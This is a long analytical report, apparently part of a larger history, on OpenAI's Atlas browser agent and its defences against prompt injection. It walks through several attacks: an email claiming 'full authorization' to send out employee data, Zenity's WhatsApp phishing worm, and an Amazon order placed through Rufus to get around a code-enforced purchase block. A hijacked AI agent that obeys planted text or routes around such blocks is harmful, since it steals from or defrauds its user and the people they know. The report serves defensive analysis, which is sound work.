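In February, OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that disables some features entirely when OpenAI cannot provide "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety". Agent mode is one of these features, so OpenAI evidently did not think it could give such a guarantee for a browser agent. In December it had written that prompt injection makes such guarantees challenging. The February announcement mentions Atlas only in connection with the warning labels, which leaves unclear whether Lockdown Mode also turned off agent mode in the browser. If it did, Atlas users could have this protection only by giving up the feature that made Atlas a browser agent.

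Willison (2026) wrote that Lockdown Mode "looks really good to me". He has long warned of what he calls the *lethal trifecta*, the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents attackers from stealing the data, and he thinks the ability to send data out is by far the easiest to remove without making the system much less useful. He particularly liked that OpenAI enforces Lockdown Mode's limits with deterministic mechanisms rather than another AI model that an attacker could also fool.

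Willison also concluded that without Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT cannot be relied on to stop a determined data thief. Stuckey wrote that it was not meant for everyone, but that the loss of functionality was worthwhile for people whose identity, work or data puts them at elevated risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* lists what personal users lose, including the Finances tool and shopping agents.

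Stuckey's advice makes sense for an executive who expects to be a target. It is less helpful for an accountant at a small company, who may not know that attackers are interested in them. In October, Willison had objected to OpenAI leaving users to decide when logged-in mode was safe. With Lockdown Mode, users decide only once and code enforces the decision afterwards, but they still have to know that they need it.

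### Elevated Risk labels

In the February announcement, OpenAI also introduced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for a few existing features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. The label marks network-related capabilities whose risks the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the most common of these risks is prompt injection. OpenAI's standard warranties do not cover labelled features.

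OpenAI's example is the setting that gives Codex internet access. The label appears on the settings screen with an explanation of what changes and when access is appropriate. Users can also restrict Codex to certain domains there. This is a better place for a warning than Stuckey's post on X because people see it when they turn the feature on, but the label does nothing to stop an attack.

In the February announcement, OpenAI wrote that it "will remove" the label once it determines that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". On the help page, it wrote only that it "may remove" the label once it determines that the risks are "reasonably mitigated for users". Neither version includes a success rate the feature must reach, a test it must pass or a role for anyone outside the company. OpenAI also said that it would keep updating which features carry the label,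 so a feature without the label has not necessarily met the condition.

### Injection as social engineering

Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, who wrote the January post on links, explained the reasoning behind these measures on 11 March in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). They wrote that early attacks could be as simple as adding direct instructions for AI agents to a Wikipedia article, and that models with no training on hostile content often followed them. As models improved, attackers began to use social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access.

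OpenAI had called prompt injection a type of social engineering in November, and in March it applied that comparison to system design. Shadwell and Spânu consider a customer service agent who can give refunds and gift cards. Some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived, and some may make threats. The agent's employer gives its staff rules to follow but expects that someone will eventually mislead them. It therefore uses software to flag messages that look like phishing and to cap how much any agent can refund, which limits the loss when a lie succeeds.

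Shadwell and Spânu want developers to treat AI agents in the same way. They recommend asking which controls would apply to a human in a similar job and building those. They expect a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person does, but say using one is not always feasible or cost-effective. Their advice therefore implies that developers should limit what an agent can do without waiting for such a model.

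The analogy fits money better than some other harms. A company can set a refund limit because it knows roughly what one bad refund costs. A limit on embarrassing emails is harder to set because even one may be too many. A con artist also has to fool each clerk separately, whereas a text that fools one copy of a model may fool every copy.

Shadwell and Spânu illustrate the new style of attack with the email Radware reported. It looks like an ordinary follow-up about a company restructuring, with a list of tasks for the recipient. Further down, it states that the user's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and should submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system, whose own address the attacker controlled.

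OpenAI reported that the attack worked 50% of the time in testing. That figure is for one email and one user request, which asked Deep Research to read the day's emails and check every source with information about a new employee process. The request matched the subject of the attacker's email and gave the agent a reason to follow the email's links. The 50% figure therefore doesn't measure how often prompt injection works against ChatGPT in general, and OpenAI had fixed the flaw seven months earlier. Radware reported a 100% success rate for the final version of its attack. The difference may be because Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable variant a day after its first report.

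### Why filters miss these attacks

Many security products put a classifier between the agent and the outside world, an approach that Shadwell and Spânu call "AI firewalling". They wrote that these systems do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because the classifier must in effect detect a lie, often without the information it needs. In the restructuring email, for example, the hostile sentence is a claim about what the company permits, and a classifier cannot tell from the email alone whether the claim is true.

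In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested this directly with 4,200 generated pairs of business emails, each pair differing in a single clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement. One version claims that company policy has already authorised the recipient's email assistant to send an acknowledgment, while the other says that an automated reply would be fine. Neither contains phrases such as "ignore all instructions".

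The researchers ran two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier on all 8,400 emails and measured how well each separated the two kinds, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The older version scored 0.43 and the newer one 0.59. The test is difficult for Prompt Guard because Meta trained it to spot typical injection wording, but attackers can avoid that wording. The classifier also saw only the emails, and whether a reply is appropriate depends partly on what the user asked the assistant to do.

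Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found the same weakness in training. They tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta and SecAlign, a version of it trained to resist injections. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should not have replied to any emails, but the ordinary model replied to 54.0% of those that claimed authority and SecAlign replied to 88.2%. The researchers suggest that the training had suppressed responses to typical injection patterns without teaching the model to respect the limits of the user's request. The replies only confirmed receipt of a document, so they did little harm, but an attacker could use the same kind of claim to ask for something worse.

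### Two attacks, from source to sink

Shadwell and Spânu combine the customer service model with source-sink analysis, an established method in security engineering. The *source* is the channel through which an attacker influences the system. The *sink* is a capability that becomes harmful under that influence, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. An attack needs both, so a defender who controls the sink can stop it even when the attacker's text has fooled the AI model.

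In the Radware attack, the source is the email about restructuring and the sink is the agent's ability to load a web address. OpenAI protects this sink with the check it described in January, which it calls Safe Url in the March post. The web address contains an employee's name and home address, so it will not match anything the crawler has recorded. OpenAI then either blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way, or shows the user the information that would go out and asks for confirmation.

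In the other case, an attacker makes the agent send an unwanted email from the user's account, as OpenAI's automated attacker did with a resignation letter. The source is again an email in the inbox, but the sink is the send button. The agent uses a mail site where the user is already signed in and never has to load an address on the attacker's site, so Safe Url would not stop the email. A warning when the agent opens the mailbox would not help either, since the user asked it to go there.

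| | Private data in a link | Unwanted email from the user's account |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An email or web page the agent reads | An email the agent reads |
| Sink | Loading an address on the attacker's site | Sending mail from a signed-in account |
| Safe Url | Blocks the request or asks the user | Does not apply |
| Confirmation before sending email | Does not apply, because the agent sends no email | The main safeguard, if the agent asks |
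| Logged-out mode | Keeps account data out of reach, but not what the user has typed | Leaves the agent without a mailbox to send from |
| Lockdown Mode | Keeps the request inside OpenAI's network | Turns off agent mode |

The tax-document attack belongs in the second column, even though its purpose is theft, because the agent forwards the documents by email and no private data appears in a web address. Safe Url therefore protects against only one of the ways attackers can steal data through an agent in a signed-in browser.

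*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends a separate defence for each kind of harm. It suggests preventing data theft with software that tracks how untrusted web content influences the agent's decisions, and asking a person before high-impact actions such as purchases. OpenAI wrote that neither dangerous actions nor transmissions of sensitive information should happen "silently or without appropriate safeguards", but every mechanism it described in detail in the March post deals with outgoing data. To stop the unwanted email, Atlas users still depended on the agent asking for confirmation, as OpenAI had trained it to do. In the customer service analogy, staff are trained to ask a manager before giving a large refund, but the payment system has no limit.

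### Containment alongside training

OpenAI did not present these measures as a replacement for its December method. It wrote in March that most attempts to steal information from a ChatGPT conversation fail because the agent's safety training makes it refuse, and that Safe Url handles the cases where the agent is convinced. It also said it would use what it learns about social engineering to design its applications and train its models. It continued to train models against automated attackers, and presented GPT-Red in July.

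Combining training with limits in code is stronger than using two layers of the same kind. In Stuckey's defence in depth, a text that fools the agent might also fool the monitor. Safe Url compares an address with a list, so the persuasiveness of the attacker's email doesn't affect the result. Training is still necessary for harms that no code limits, such as a skewed recommendation, a wrong answer caused by a hostile file in Lockdown Mode, or an email that the agent sends without asking.

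The March post also moved OpenAI closer to David C and Bargury, who had both put hard limits ahead of further training.

Later research complicates the claim that injection and social engineering are one problem. *SoK* (2026), a classification of injection attacks, treats social engineering as only one of six classes. Another is structural spoofing, in which the attacker forges the markers or tool results that a model uses to identify where text came from. A human clerk has no close equivalent of this weakness, so asking what controls a human would need may not reveal it.

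*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares how models handle social engineering with and without an added injection. On one of its measures of vulnerability, where higher is worse, GPT-6 scored 16.9% under social engineering alone, the lowest of the base models, but 42.5% when an injection was added. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because detecting the injection made it more cautious about everything else. The paper concludes that the two kinds of resistance are separate abilities, and if so, developers have to train and test for both. A spending limit or a blocked connection works the same way whichever ability has failed, so the result strengthens OpenAI's case for containment.

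Containment can also stop an agent from doing legitimate work, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain in an informal impossibility argument. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of the department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the claim is true, but if it is false, the email is an attack. The agent cannot tell which without evidence from outside the email. A rule against acting on such claims blocks real refunds, while a rule that allows it lets the attacker through. They conclude that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests.

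An agent can avoid the dilemma when it can check the claim, for example by looking up the approval in the company's own records. A browser agent working across the open web often has no such record to consult. With Lockdown Mode, OpenAI accepted the loss of legitimate uses for a small group of people, while leaving agent mode on, with a label, for everyone else.

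## July 2026 onward: the Black Hat findings, the end of Atlas and its successors

Zenity had sent OpenAI a report in January 2026 showing what a hijacked Atlas agent could do to its user, so OpenAI already had it while adding these limits. Zenity presented the findings on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, four days before Atlas stopped working.

### Unwanted messages and an unauthorised order

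Zenity's *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks. In one, the agent sent a phishing message to all the user's WhatsApp contacts. In the other, it filled a cart on the user's Amazon account, changed the delivery address to the attacker's, and got an unauthorised order placed. Both began with a harmless request from the user, who did not have to click on anything. According to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*, the WhatsApp attack resembled a worm, because the message asked each contact to take the same step that had exposed the sender.

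The harm came from actions in signed-in accounts, as with the resignation letter that OpenAI's automated attacker produced in December. OpenAI's Safe Url check does not cover such actions. The WhatsApp attack also affected people who may never have chosen to use a browser agent. They received a phishing message from someone they knew, which is more convincing than one from a stranger.

Zenity lists four safeguards that Atlas had against this: a classifier for suspicious pages, another for injections, a check on whether the user meant to act on a sensitive site, and a requirement to ask before sending a message. All four depended on a model's judgment and failed. Atlas kept marking WhatsApp as sensitive while the agent sent the messages.

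Zenity found the rule about confirming messages in Atlas's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with the user's request. A rule placed there is text that the model weighs against the attacker's text.

The block on purchases worked differently. Atlas would not let the agent click Amazon's final purchase button, and after a couple of days of failing to get past this limit, the researchers concluded that OpenAI had enforced it in code. The order still went through because the agent asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place it. Nobody had hijacked Rufus, which treated the request as coming from the customer.

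This is the strongest result in the research for anyone designing such limits. The code stopped the agent from clicking a button, but it did not protect the user from an unauthorised order, because Amazon offered a second way to place one. Rufus was a confused deputy in David C's sense, since it could place orders but could not tell whose request it was carrying out. OpenAI could also bar its agent from messaging Rufus, but other shops have assistants too, and new ones will appear. A limit applied when the order is placed would cover every route. For example, Amazon could require the customer's password for any order to a new address, though this would somewhat inconvenience people who send gifts.

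Zenity shows that the attacks were possible but gives no success rate. It also does not specify which version of Atlas it tested or when. OpenAI announced its December update on the 22nd, twenty days before it received Zenity's report, but the researchers may have done their testing before the update. The findings therefore do not show whether the newly trained agent resisted these attacks any better.

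### Whether OpenAI fixed the flaw

Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report on 17 February, four days after it introduced Lockdown Mode. It described "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and called resilience to such attacks an active area of work.

Zenity and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of whether the problem had been fixed. In August, Zenity wrote that "there is no patch", and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that the findings "remain unpatched". But OpenAI told WIRED that it had "deployed an update to address the issue" earlier in the year and had strengthened the protections in Atlas. It added that the protections also covered the browser features of the new ChatGPT app, according to NDTV and The Indian Express.

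Zenity and OpenAI disagree partly about what counts as a patch. In ordinary software, developers stop an attack by correcting the faulty code. Zenity argues that Atlas had no faulty code to correct, because a browser agent's whole job is to read content and act on it. An update could have stopped the two reported attacks without changing that design, in which case both companies would be right. They would disagree on the facts only if the same attacks still worked on the updated browser. Zenity describes no retest, and OpenAI did not explain in its reply what the update changed.

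OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes do not settle the matter. A build of 24 February, a week after OpenAI acknowledged the report, made the agent more persistent at repetitive work such as going through hundreds of emails. Builds in early March brought bug fixes and support for several ChatGPT logins. OpenAI may also have changed the model or the classifiers on its servers without issuing a new build. The February change mattered for security because greater persistence would also help a hijacked agent work through a long contact list.

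Wang and colleagues found that Atlas still leaked private data in mid-2026, which supports Zenity on the general point. They used their own attacks, so they measured the underlying weakness rather than the effect of OpenAI's update on the reported attacks.

Zenity also benefits commercially if security teams conclude that browser makers cannot solve the problem themselves. In December 2025, it announced that its security platform would cover agentic browsers, starting with Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Dia. The software finds these browsers on an organisation's computers, monitors what they do and applies rules against data loss. Zenity's claim that no patch is possible therefore deserves more scepticism, although David C, who works for a government body, reached much the same view of prompt injection in general.

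The attacks are less open to doubt. OpenAI acknowledged the report, and in its reply to WIRED it discussed addressing the issue and did not dispute that the attacks had worked. Zenity also called Atlas "the most hardened agentic browser we have tested", praise that also makes Zenity's own result more impressive.

### Other companies' browsers

The researchers found more than 20 flaws in browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, The Indian Express reported. Depending on the product, an attacker could reach the user's computer, download internal files, take over a password manager or buy things. Atlas was harder to compromise than the other tools.

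Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome did worse than Atlas in some respects. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could read a victim's inbox, share every file in the victim's Google Drive with their own account, and take over Slack and X accounts. Anthropic classified the reports as "informative", a category companies generally use for reports they do not think need an immediate fix.

Zenity advised all of them to build hard limits into code, give agents no more privileges than they need, and assume that someone will turn the agents against their users. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, told WIRED that people should plan carefully how much browser access and freedom to act they give agents. He had also called for hard boundaries in October 2025, and the purchase block is the best evidence in the Atlas research for his position. The order placed through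 Rufus shows that a boundary's effectiveness depends heavily on where developers put it.

### The end of Atlas

OpenAI had been planning for months to merge Atlas into another product. On 20 March 2026, MacRumors' *OpenAI 'Superapp' to Merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas Browser* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company would first expand its Codex app beyond coding and then merge ChatGPT and Atlas into it.

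OpenAI made the merger official on 9 July. Its announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that uses a person's apps and files and can work on a project for hours, and a desktop app that combined ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI also said it would "begin sunsetting the standalone Atlas browser". Users had about 30 days to save their bookmarks before Atlas stopped working on 9 August.

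OpenAI explained the retirement as consolidation, writing in its notice that it was moving the agent's browser work into ChatGPT and Codex and using what it had learned from Atlas to build a more capable browser there. Android Authority reported that James Sun of OpenAI thanked Atlas users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser".

Journalists disagreed about whether the end of Atlas was a failure. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) called it a change in strategy, because OpenAI had split Atlas's functions between the desktop app and a Chrome extension. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) placed it among wider cuts to "side quests", including the Sora video app, as OpenAI tried to catch up with Anthropic in productivity software. Weak demand may also have contributed. The Indian Express reported that browser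 agents had attracted fewer users than the industry expected, partly because they need so much computing power.

None of these accounts gives prompt injection as a reason for the closure, and OpenAI mentioned it in neither the July announcement nor the retirement notice. The notice does give one security reason for leaving Atlas, but it would apply to any abandoned browser: browsers need constant maintenance, and a discontinued one may stop receiving security updates. OpenAI had known about Zenity's findings for six months by July, so they could have influenced the decision. But OpenAI gave Atlas's successors more access, which would be unlikely if it were retreating from browser agents because of injection.

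### Three browsers in place of one

OpenAI replaced Atlas with three ways for ChatGPT to use the web:

- **The built-in browser** is part of the ChatGPT desktop app for macOS and Windows. It has its own cookies and logins.
- **The Chrome extension** works inside the user's existing Chrome profile, with its open tabs and signed-in accounts.
- **The cloud browser** runs on OpenAI's servers and carries on with a task after the user has shut the computer.

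Zenity counted the agent's lack of access to the computer's files among the real boundaries in Atlas. The ChatGPT desktop app has fewer such limits. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT can start downloads and "may ask" before saving a file, and the browser supports extensions. OpenAI wrote in July that ChatGPT on desktop can also use local files and, through a feature called Computer Use, click and type in other programs.

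These abilities make the agent much more useful, for example by letting it download an invoice and enter it in a spreadsheet. But an attacker who hijacks the agent can use them too, so permission requests and settings now have to provide some of the protection that Atlas got from a missing feature. Organisations can restrict the agent more than individuals can, because OpenAI lets their administrators set policies for its network access and, on the web version, restrict sensitive actions in connected systems.

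| | Agent mode in Atlas | Built-in browser | Chrome extension | Cloud browser since 25 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The user's Atlas browser | The ChatGPT desktop app | The user's Chrome browser | OpenAI's servers |
| Accounts within reach | Every account signed in to in Atlas, or none in logged-out mode without approval | Accounts the user signs in to inside that browser | Every account signed in to in Chrome | Accounts the user has signed in to there, until the session ends |
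| Main checks by the user | Confirmations, plus Watch Mode on some sensitive sites | Approval of new websites | Review of the active account | Approval of new websites by default, plus confirmation of each booking and payment |

### What became of logged-out mode

Of the three, the Chrome extension most resembles agent mode with the user signed in, and it carries the same risk. OpenAI recommends it only for tasks that need the user's existing accounts, tabs or extensions, and suggests the built-in browser for public pages.

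The built-in browser starts much like logged-out mode because it does not share the user's Chrome profile. If the user never signs in to anything there, a hijacked agent has no mailbox to search. But the browser offers password management and autofill, and it keeps users signed in until they clear its data. Users who find it convenient may gradually sign in to the accounts that the separation was protecting.

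For its first weeks, the cloud browser was stricter than logged-out mode. An early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that the browser did not accept credentials, sign in to websites or complete payments, and that a task stopped if a site required any of these. The browser could check whether a restaurant had a free table or find an item in a nearby shop. An injection on a public page could have given the user a wrong answer, but it could not have used the user's accounts through that browser.

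OpenAI dropped this restriction on 25 August, just over two weeks after Atlas closed. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* describes the new procedure. When the agent reaches a login page, it stops and shows the user a form. The password goes straight to the remote browser without the model seeing it. A separate model first checks the page for signs of phishing. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* notes that the session is separate from the tabs, cookies and passwords on the user's own computer.

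This procedure protects the password well, since an attacker cannot persuade a model to reveal something it never received. It protects the account less well, because the site leaves a cookie in the cloud browser that keeps the user signed in for later tasks until it expires. Notebookcheck points out that such a cookie is enough to enter an account without a password or a second factor. An attacker would not need to steal the cookie, because a hijacked agent already works inside the signed-in session.

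The separation still limits the damage compared with Atlas. Someone who has signed in to one shop in the cloud browser has exposed only that shop, whereas an Atlas user in logged-in mode exposed every account open in the browser. Each added login weakens the protection, and users can restore it by clearing the stored data for one site or all of them. Doing that after every task would come close to logged-out mode, but users would have to sign in again each time.

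### Approvals instead of watching

Watch Mode was supposed to keep a person looking at the screen while the agent worked on a sensitive site. The cloud browser could hardly do the same, since it is meant to keep working while the user is away. OpenAI instead asks for decisions at particular moments. Notebookcheck lists three settings for new websites:

- **Always ask**, the default, requests approval for every new site.
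- **Auto approve** lets ChatGPT check the address and stop only if something looks unsafe.
- **Always allow** permits everything. OpenAI's own note on this setting is "This is not recommended."

The user also confirms each booking and payment, even on sites they have approved. The built-in browser has a similar check on new sites, except those the user has already allowed.

Asking users to approve each new site is a fairer demand on them than Watch Mode, because most people can answer a question but few will watch a slow agent for ten minutes. It would also have helped against the WhatsApp attack in some cases, since a user who had asked for help with a newsletter would have good reason to refuse a request to open WhatsApp. But the request appears only for new sites, so a user who had approved WhatsApp the week before would not be asked about the site again.

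In the tax-document attack, the agent never leaves the mail site, which the user must approve for the task to begin, so website approval doesn't stop the attack. The outcome depends on whether the agent asks before forwarding the documents. Notebookcheck lists bookings and payments, but not emails, as actions that need separate confirmation. In Zenity's test on Atlas, the requirement to ask before sending messages failed.

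OpenAI added a further check, called Auto-review, to ChatGPT Work. Its most advanced models review important actions involving connected tools before they happen, to help prevent unauthorised sharing of sensitive information. Auto-review is more useful than a warning in the agent's own instructions, because a second model checks the action itself and doesn't depend on the first model following a rule. Like the monitors in Atlas, it still relies on judgment. OpenAI's announcement describes it for connected tools and APIs (the channels through which programs exchange requests), so it is unclear whether it covers clicks in a browser.

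The August tests did not include the cloud browser, as Notebookcheck observed, and the browser could not yet sign in. OpenAI's assurance to WIRED that Atlas's protections extend to the new app is therefore the main public evidence about how well the successors resist the attacks Zenity reported.

### OpenAI's position after Atlas

OpenAI has continued to treat prompt injection as an open problem. In August, it told WIRED that the attacks were a subject of active research, according to The Indian Express. In the version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* that covers signing in, OpenAI wrote that it tests for prompt injection, phishing and unintended actions, but that "those safeguards do not eliminate every risk". The Atlas launch post, which Willison quoted in October 2025, had almost the same warning: "These efforts don't eliminate every risk".

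Both statements acknowledge the remaining risk without saying whether it will last, whereas OpenAI's December post predicted that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that some attacks still succeeded against the new model, so the evidence up to early September supports OpenAI's view that the problem remains unsolved.

OpenAI's advice to users has changed more than its position on prompt injection. It now tells people to prefer a connected app to the cloud browser whenever an app can do the task. This is sound security advice because an app connection offers a defined set of actions that an administrator can allow or forbid one by one, whereas a browser lets the agent do nearly anything the user could do on the website. As it did with Atlas, OpenAI also advises users to give clear instructions, check confirmation requests and stop the task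 if something goes wrong.

OpenAI also tells users on the built-in browser's help page to "treat website content as untrusted". That is the right principle, but users can apply it only when approving a site or an action, and the agent is the one reading the content.

According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, published on 6 November 2026, OpenAI also patched a hard limit, Lockdown Mode, after researchers bypassed it and gained access to a user's entire chat history.

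## What OpenAI's statements commit it to

In December 2025, OpenAI called its work against prompt injection "a long-term commitment and one of our top priorities". A user whose agent had just forwarded their tax documents to a stranger could not tell from that statement what the company owed them. Much of what OpenAI has written on the subject states a goal or describes what the company already does, and a smaller part consists of promises that an outsider can check. OpenAI drafted only its legal terms as binding obligations. People accept those terms by using ChatGPT, and the terms make the user responsible for most of what an agent does.

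### Goals and continuing practices

OpenAI's best-known goal is for people to be able to trust the agent with their browser as they would a colleague or friend. In October, Stuckey described this friend as the "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware", but by December the description had changed to "highly competent, security-aware". The company gave no date for reaching the goal and no test of whether it had, so nobody could show that it had failed.

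In December, OpenAI also set a goal "to make Atlas meaningfully more secure with every iteration". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* states that the browser no longer receives updates, so there will be no more iterations. The goal did not cover the products that replaced Atlas.

OpenAI also described its work at the time, including training agents against its best automated attacker and looking for live attacks across its user base. These are claims of fact, so OpenAI could stop either practice without breaking a promise. It said only that it expected to keep working on the problem "for years to come". The training continued with GPT-Red and then with GPT-6 Astra.

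Rapid response is harder to check from outside because the December post set no target time. Zenity waited 37 days for OpenAI to acknowledge its report on Atlas. But OpenAI meant the response loop for attacks it found itself or saw in use, and it may handle those much faster than a researcher's report.

### Promises with an outcome

A few statements were specific enough that one can look up what happened next.

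| Date | What OpenAI promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | "a report we will publish soon" on detecting when an AI's web traffic would carry data out of a conversation | Published on 28 January 2026, 82 days later |
| 7 November 2025 | To explain its product-level protections "in more technical detail in future posts" | Done for the check on links, in the January post and paper |
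| 22 December 2025 | "We'll be sharing more on this work soon" | Posts on other defences in January and March 2026, then GPT-Red's success rates in July, for GPT-5-series models |
| 13 February 2026 | Lockdown Mode for consumers "in the coming months" | Rollout to personal accounts began on 4 June 2026 |
| 13 February 2026 | To remove Elevated Risk labels once advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks" | Open, with no date or threshold; the help page has "may remove" |
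| By June 2026 | "More policy coverage will come as we move toward GA" (general availability), for companies using Atlas | OpenAI closed Atlas on 9 August 2026; in June it was still in early access for companies |

OpenAI published the report on links and released the consumer version of Lockdown Mode within four months of promising each. Both promises were fairly easy to keep. Rehberger noted that the January post mostly explained a defence already in place, and OpenAI already offered Lockdown Mode to organisations when it promised it to everyone else.

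The December promise is harder to judge because "this work" could mean two things. If it meant defending agents against injection in general, OpenAI kept the promise five weeks later with the January post. If it meant the automated attacker, OpenAI gave the detailed account about seven months later with GPT-Red. That account included the kind of numbers the December post lacked, but for other models, so it did not show how much the December update had improved the agent in Atlas.

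The promise about labels depends entirely on OpenAI's judgment. A feature could therefore carry its label for years without OpenAI breaking its word.

### The bug bounty's 50% rule

OpenAI set a numerical threshold for one commitment, its offer to pay researchers who find injections. The Safety Bug Bounty it opened on 25 March (OpenAI, 2026) asks for reports in which an attacker's text can "reliably hijack a victim's agent", including OpenAI's browser agents, so that the agent does something harmful or leaks the user's sensitive information. The behavior must be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

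The offer is broader in one respect than the bounty OpenAI described in November, which covered only attacks that could expose user data. Sending the resignation letter exposed no user data, but it would count as a harmful action under the new rule.

The 50% condition narrows the offer again. A model may behave differently each time it reads the same page, and OpenAI's staff need to see an attack work before they can study it. But the condition also excludes attacks that would be serious at scale. An email that hijacks one agent in ten would not qualify, yet an attacker who sent it to 10,000 people whose agents read it would hijack about 1,000 of them. OpenAI measured a 50% success rate for the restructuring email that Radware used against Deep Research, so that attack would only just have qualified.

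This matters more as OpenAI's models improve. A researcher who discovered the Fake Chain-of-Thought technique today would have a strong case with GPT-5.1 but none with GPT-5.6 Sol, where it works in at most one attempt in ten. OpenAI could learn about such attacks from GPT-Red instead, but outsiders would have less reason to look for the ones GPT-Red misses.

### Warranties and the limit on damages

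OpenAI says that features with an Elevated Risk label fall "outside of the standard representations and warranties" that it makes for generally available services. A warranty is a contractual assurance about how a service will perform. OpenAI offers labelled features on an "early access basis", and under its *Service terms* of 13 November 2026, anything offered on an alpha, preview, early access or beta basis comes "as-is". OpenAI does not warrant that the user's content "will be secure or not lost or damaged", and it excludes such features from any duty to indemnify the customer, meaning to cover the customer's costs when somebody else makes a claim. Agent mode in Atlas was a preview from its first day, so the same clause would have applied to it if the wording was similar in 2025.

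The label takes very little away from individual subscribers, because OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) already provide every service "as is" and disclaim any warranty that content will be secure. Those terms apply to people outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A business with a negotiated agreement has more to lose, but the indemnities in OpenAI's service terms concern claims that ChatGPT's output infringes somebody's intellectual property, and a hijacked agent would rarely cause such a claim.

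The limit on damages matters more to a victim. OpenAI accepts no liability for indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data. It caps its total liability at what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months or $100, whichever is greater. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, however much money or private information an attacker took. OpenAI also requires most disputes to go to individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, and it bars class actions. If one malicious email hijacked thousands of agents, each victim would have to bring a separate claim for at most a few hundred dollars, and few would bother.

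These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and OpenAI acknowledges that some countries and states do not permit all of them. They cover a wrong answer about a recipe as well as a stolen document, so they are not a response to prompt injection.

A business that uses ChatGPT under the consumer terms agrees to cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims arising from that use. For example, a shopkeeper's hijacked agent might send a phishing message to every customer, as Zenity's agent did to a user's WhatsApp contacts. If a customer lost money and sued OpenAI, the terms, read literally, would require the shopkeeper to pay OpenAI's legal fees.

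### What the audits cover

Companies buying software often ask for evidence from an outside auditor, and OpenAI supplies two main kinds. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines the company's controls for security, availability, confidentiality and privacy over a set period. The latest report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. OpenAI also holds certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, and under related standards, including one for privacy. Such audits can show that a company restricts who may open its databases or reviews its risks, but they do not set a maximum success rate for prompt injections.

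OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* describes the browser as early access for companies. As late as June 2026, Atlas was outside the scope of OpenAI's SOC 2 and ISO attestations. OpenAI's existing security and compliance commitments to Enterprise customers did not apply to it either. OpenAI told companies, "Do not use Atlas with regulated, confidential, or production data," and advised running a small pilot with non-sensitive test data.

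That advice is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's launch post, which described the agent working through a team's past documents. Most employers would regard those as confidential. Enterprise customers had to switch Atlas on, but it was on by default for workspaces on the cheaper Business plan. Staff at a small firm could easily have used Atlas on client files without anyone there having read the page advising against it. Atlas also sent no records to OpenAI's compliance log system, so a company that suspected a hijack would have had little to examine.

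The compliance status of Atlas's successors is less clear. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex as in scope for SOC 2 and both ISO standards it tracks, and ChatGPT Business for two of the three. ChatGPT Work, the built-in browser and the Chrome extension are not listed separately. They may count as parts of ChatGPT Enterprise or Codex, which would be natural since Codex now shares a desktop app with ChatGPT. But the audit period ended on 30 June, nine days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work and the merged app, and eight weeks before it let the cloud browser sign in to accounts. The latest SOC 2 report therefore can't show how controls worked in those products once customers were using them.

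OpenAI's agreement for hospitals and other organisations with health data covers web search only in an offline form that uses its own index. Customers may choose to switch on features the agreement does not cover.

Logging has improved since Atlas, though not enough to trace a hijack. According to Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work* (2026), the compliance logs for ChatGPT Work include prompts and responses but not files, actions or tool calls. In the company's example, an agent follows hidden instructions in a support ticket to email out the customer list. The logs show the employee's request and the agent's final reply, but not the export or the email. Harmonic Security is a vendor with an interest in such gaps, but it cites OpenAI's own guidance for administrators as its source for this one. The employer would have to look for the theft in its mail and customer system records.

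### Who answers for a hijacked agent

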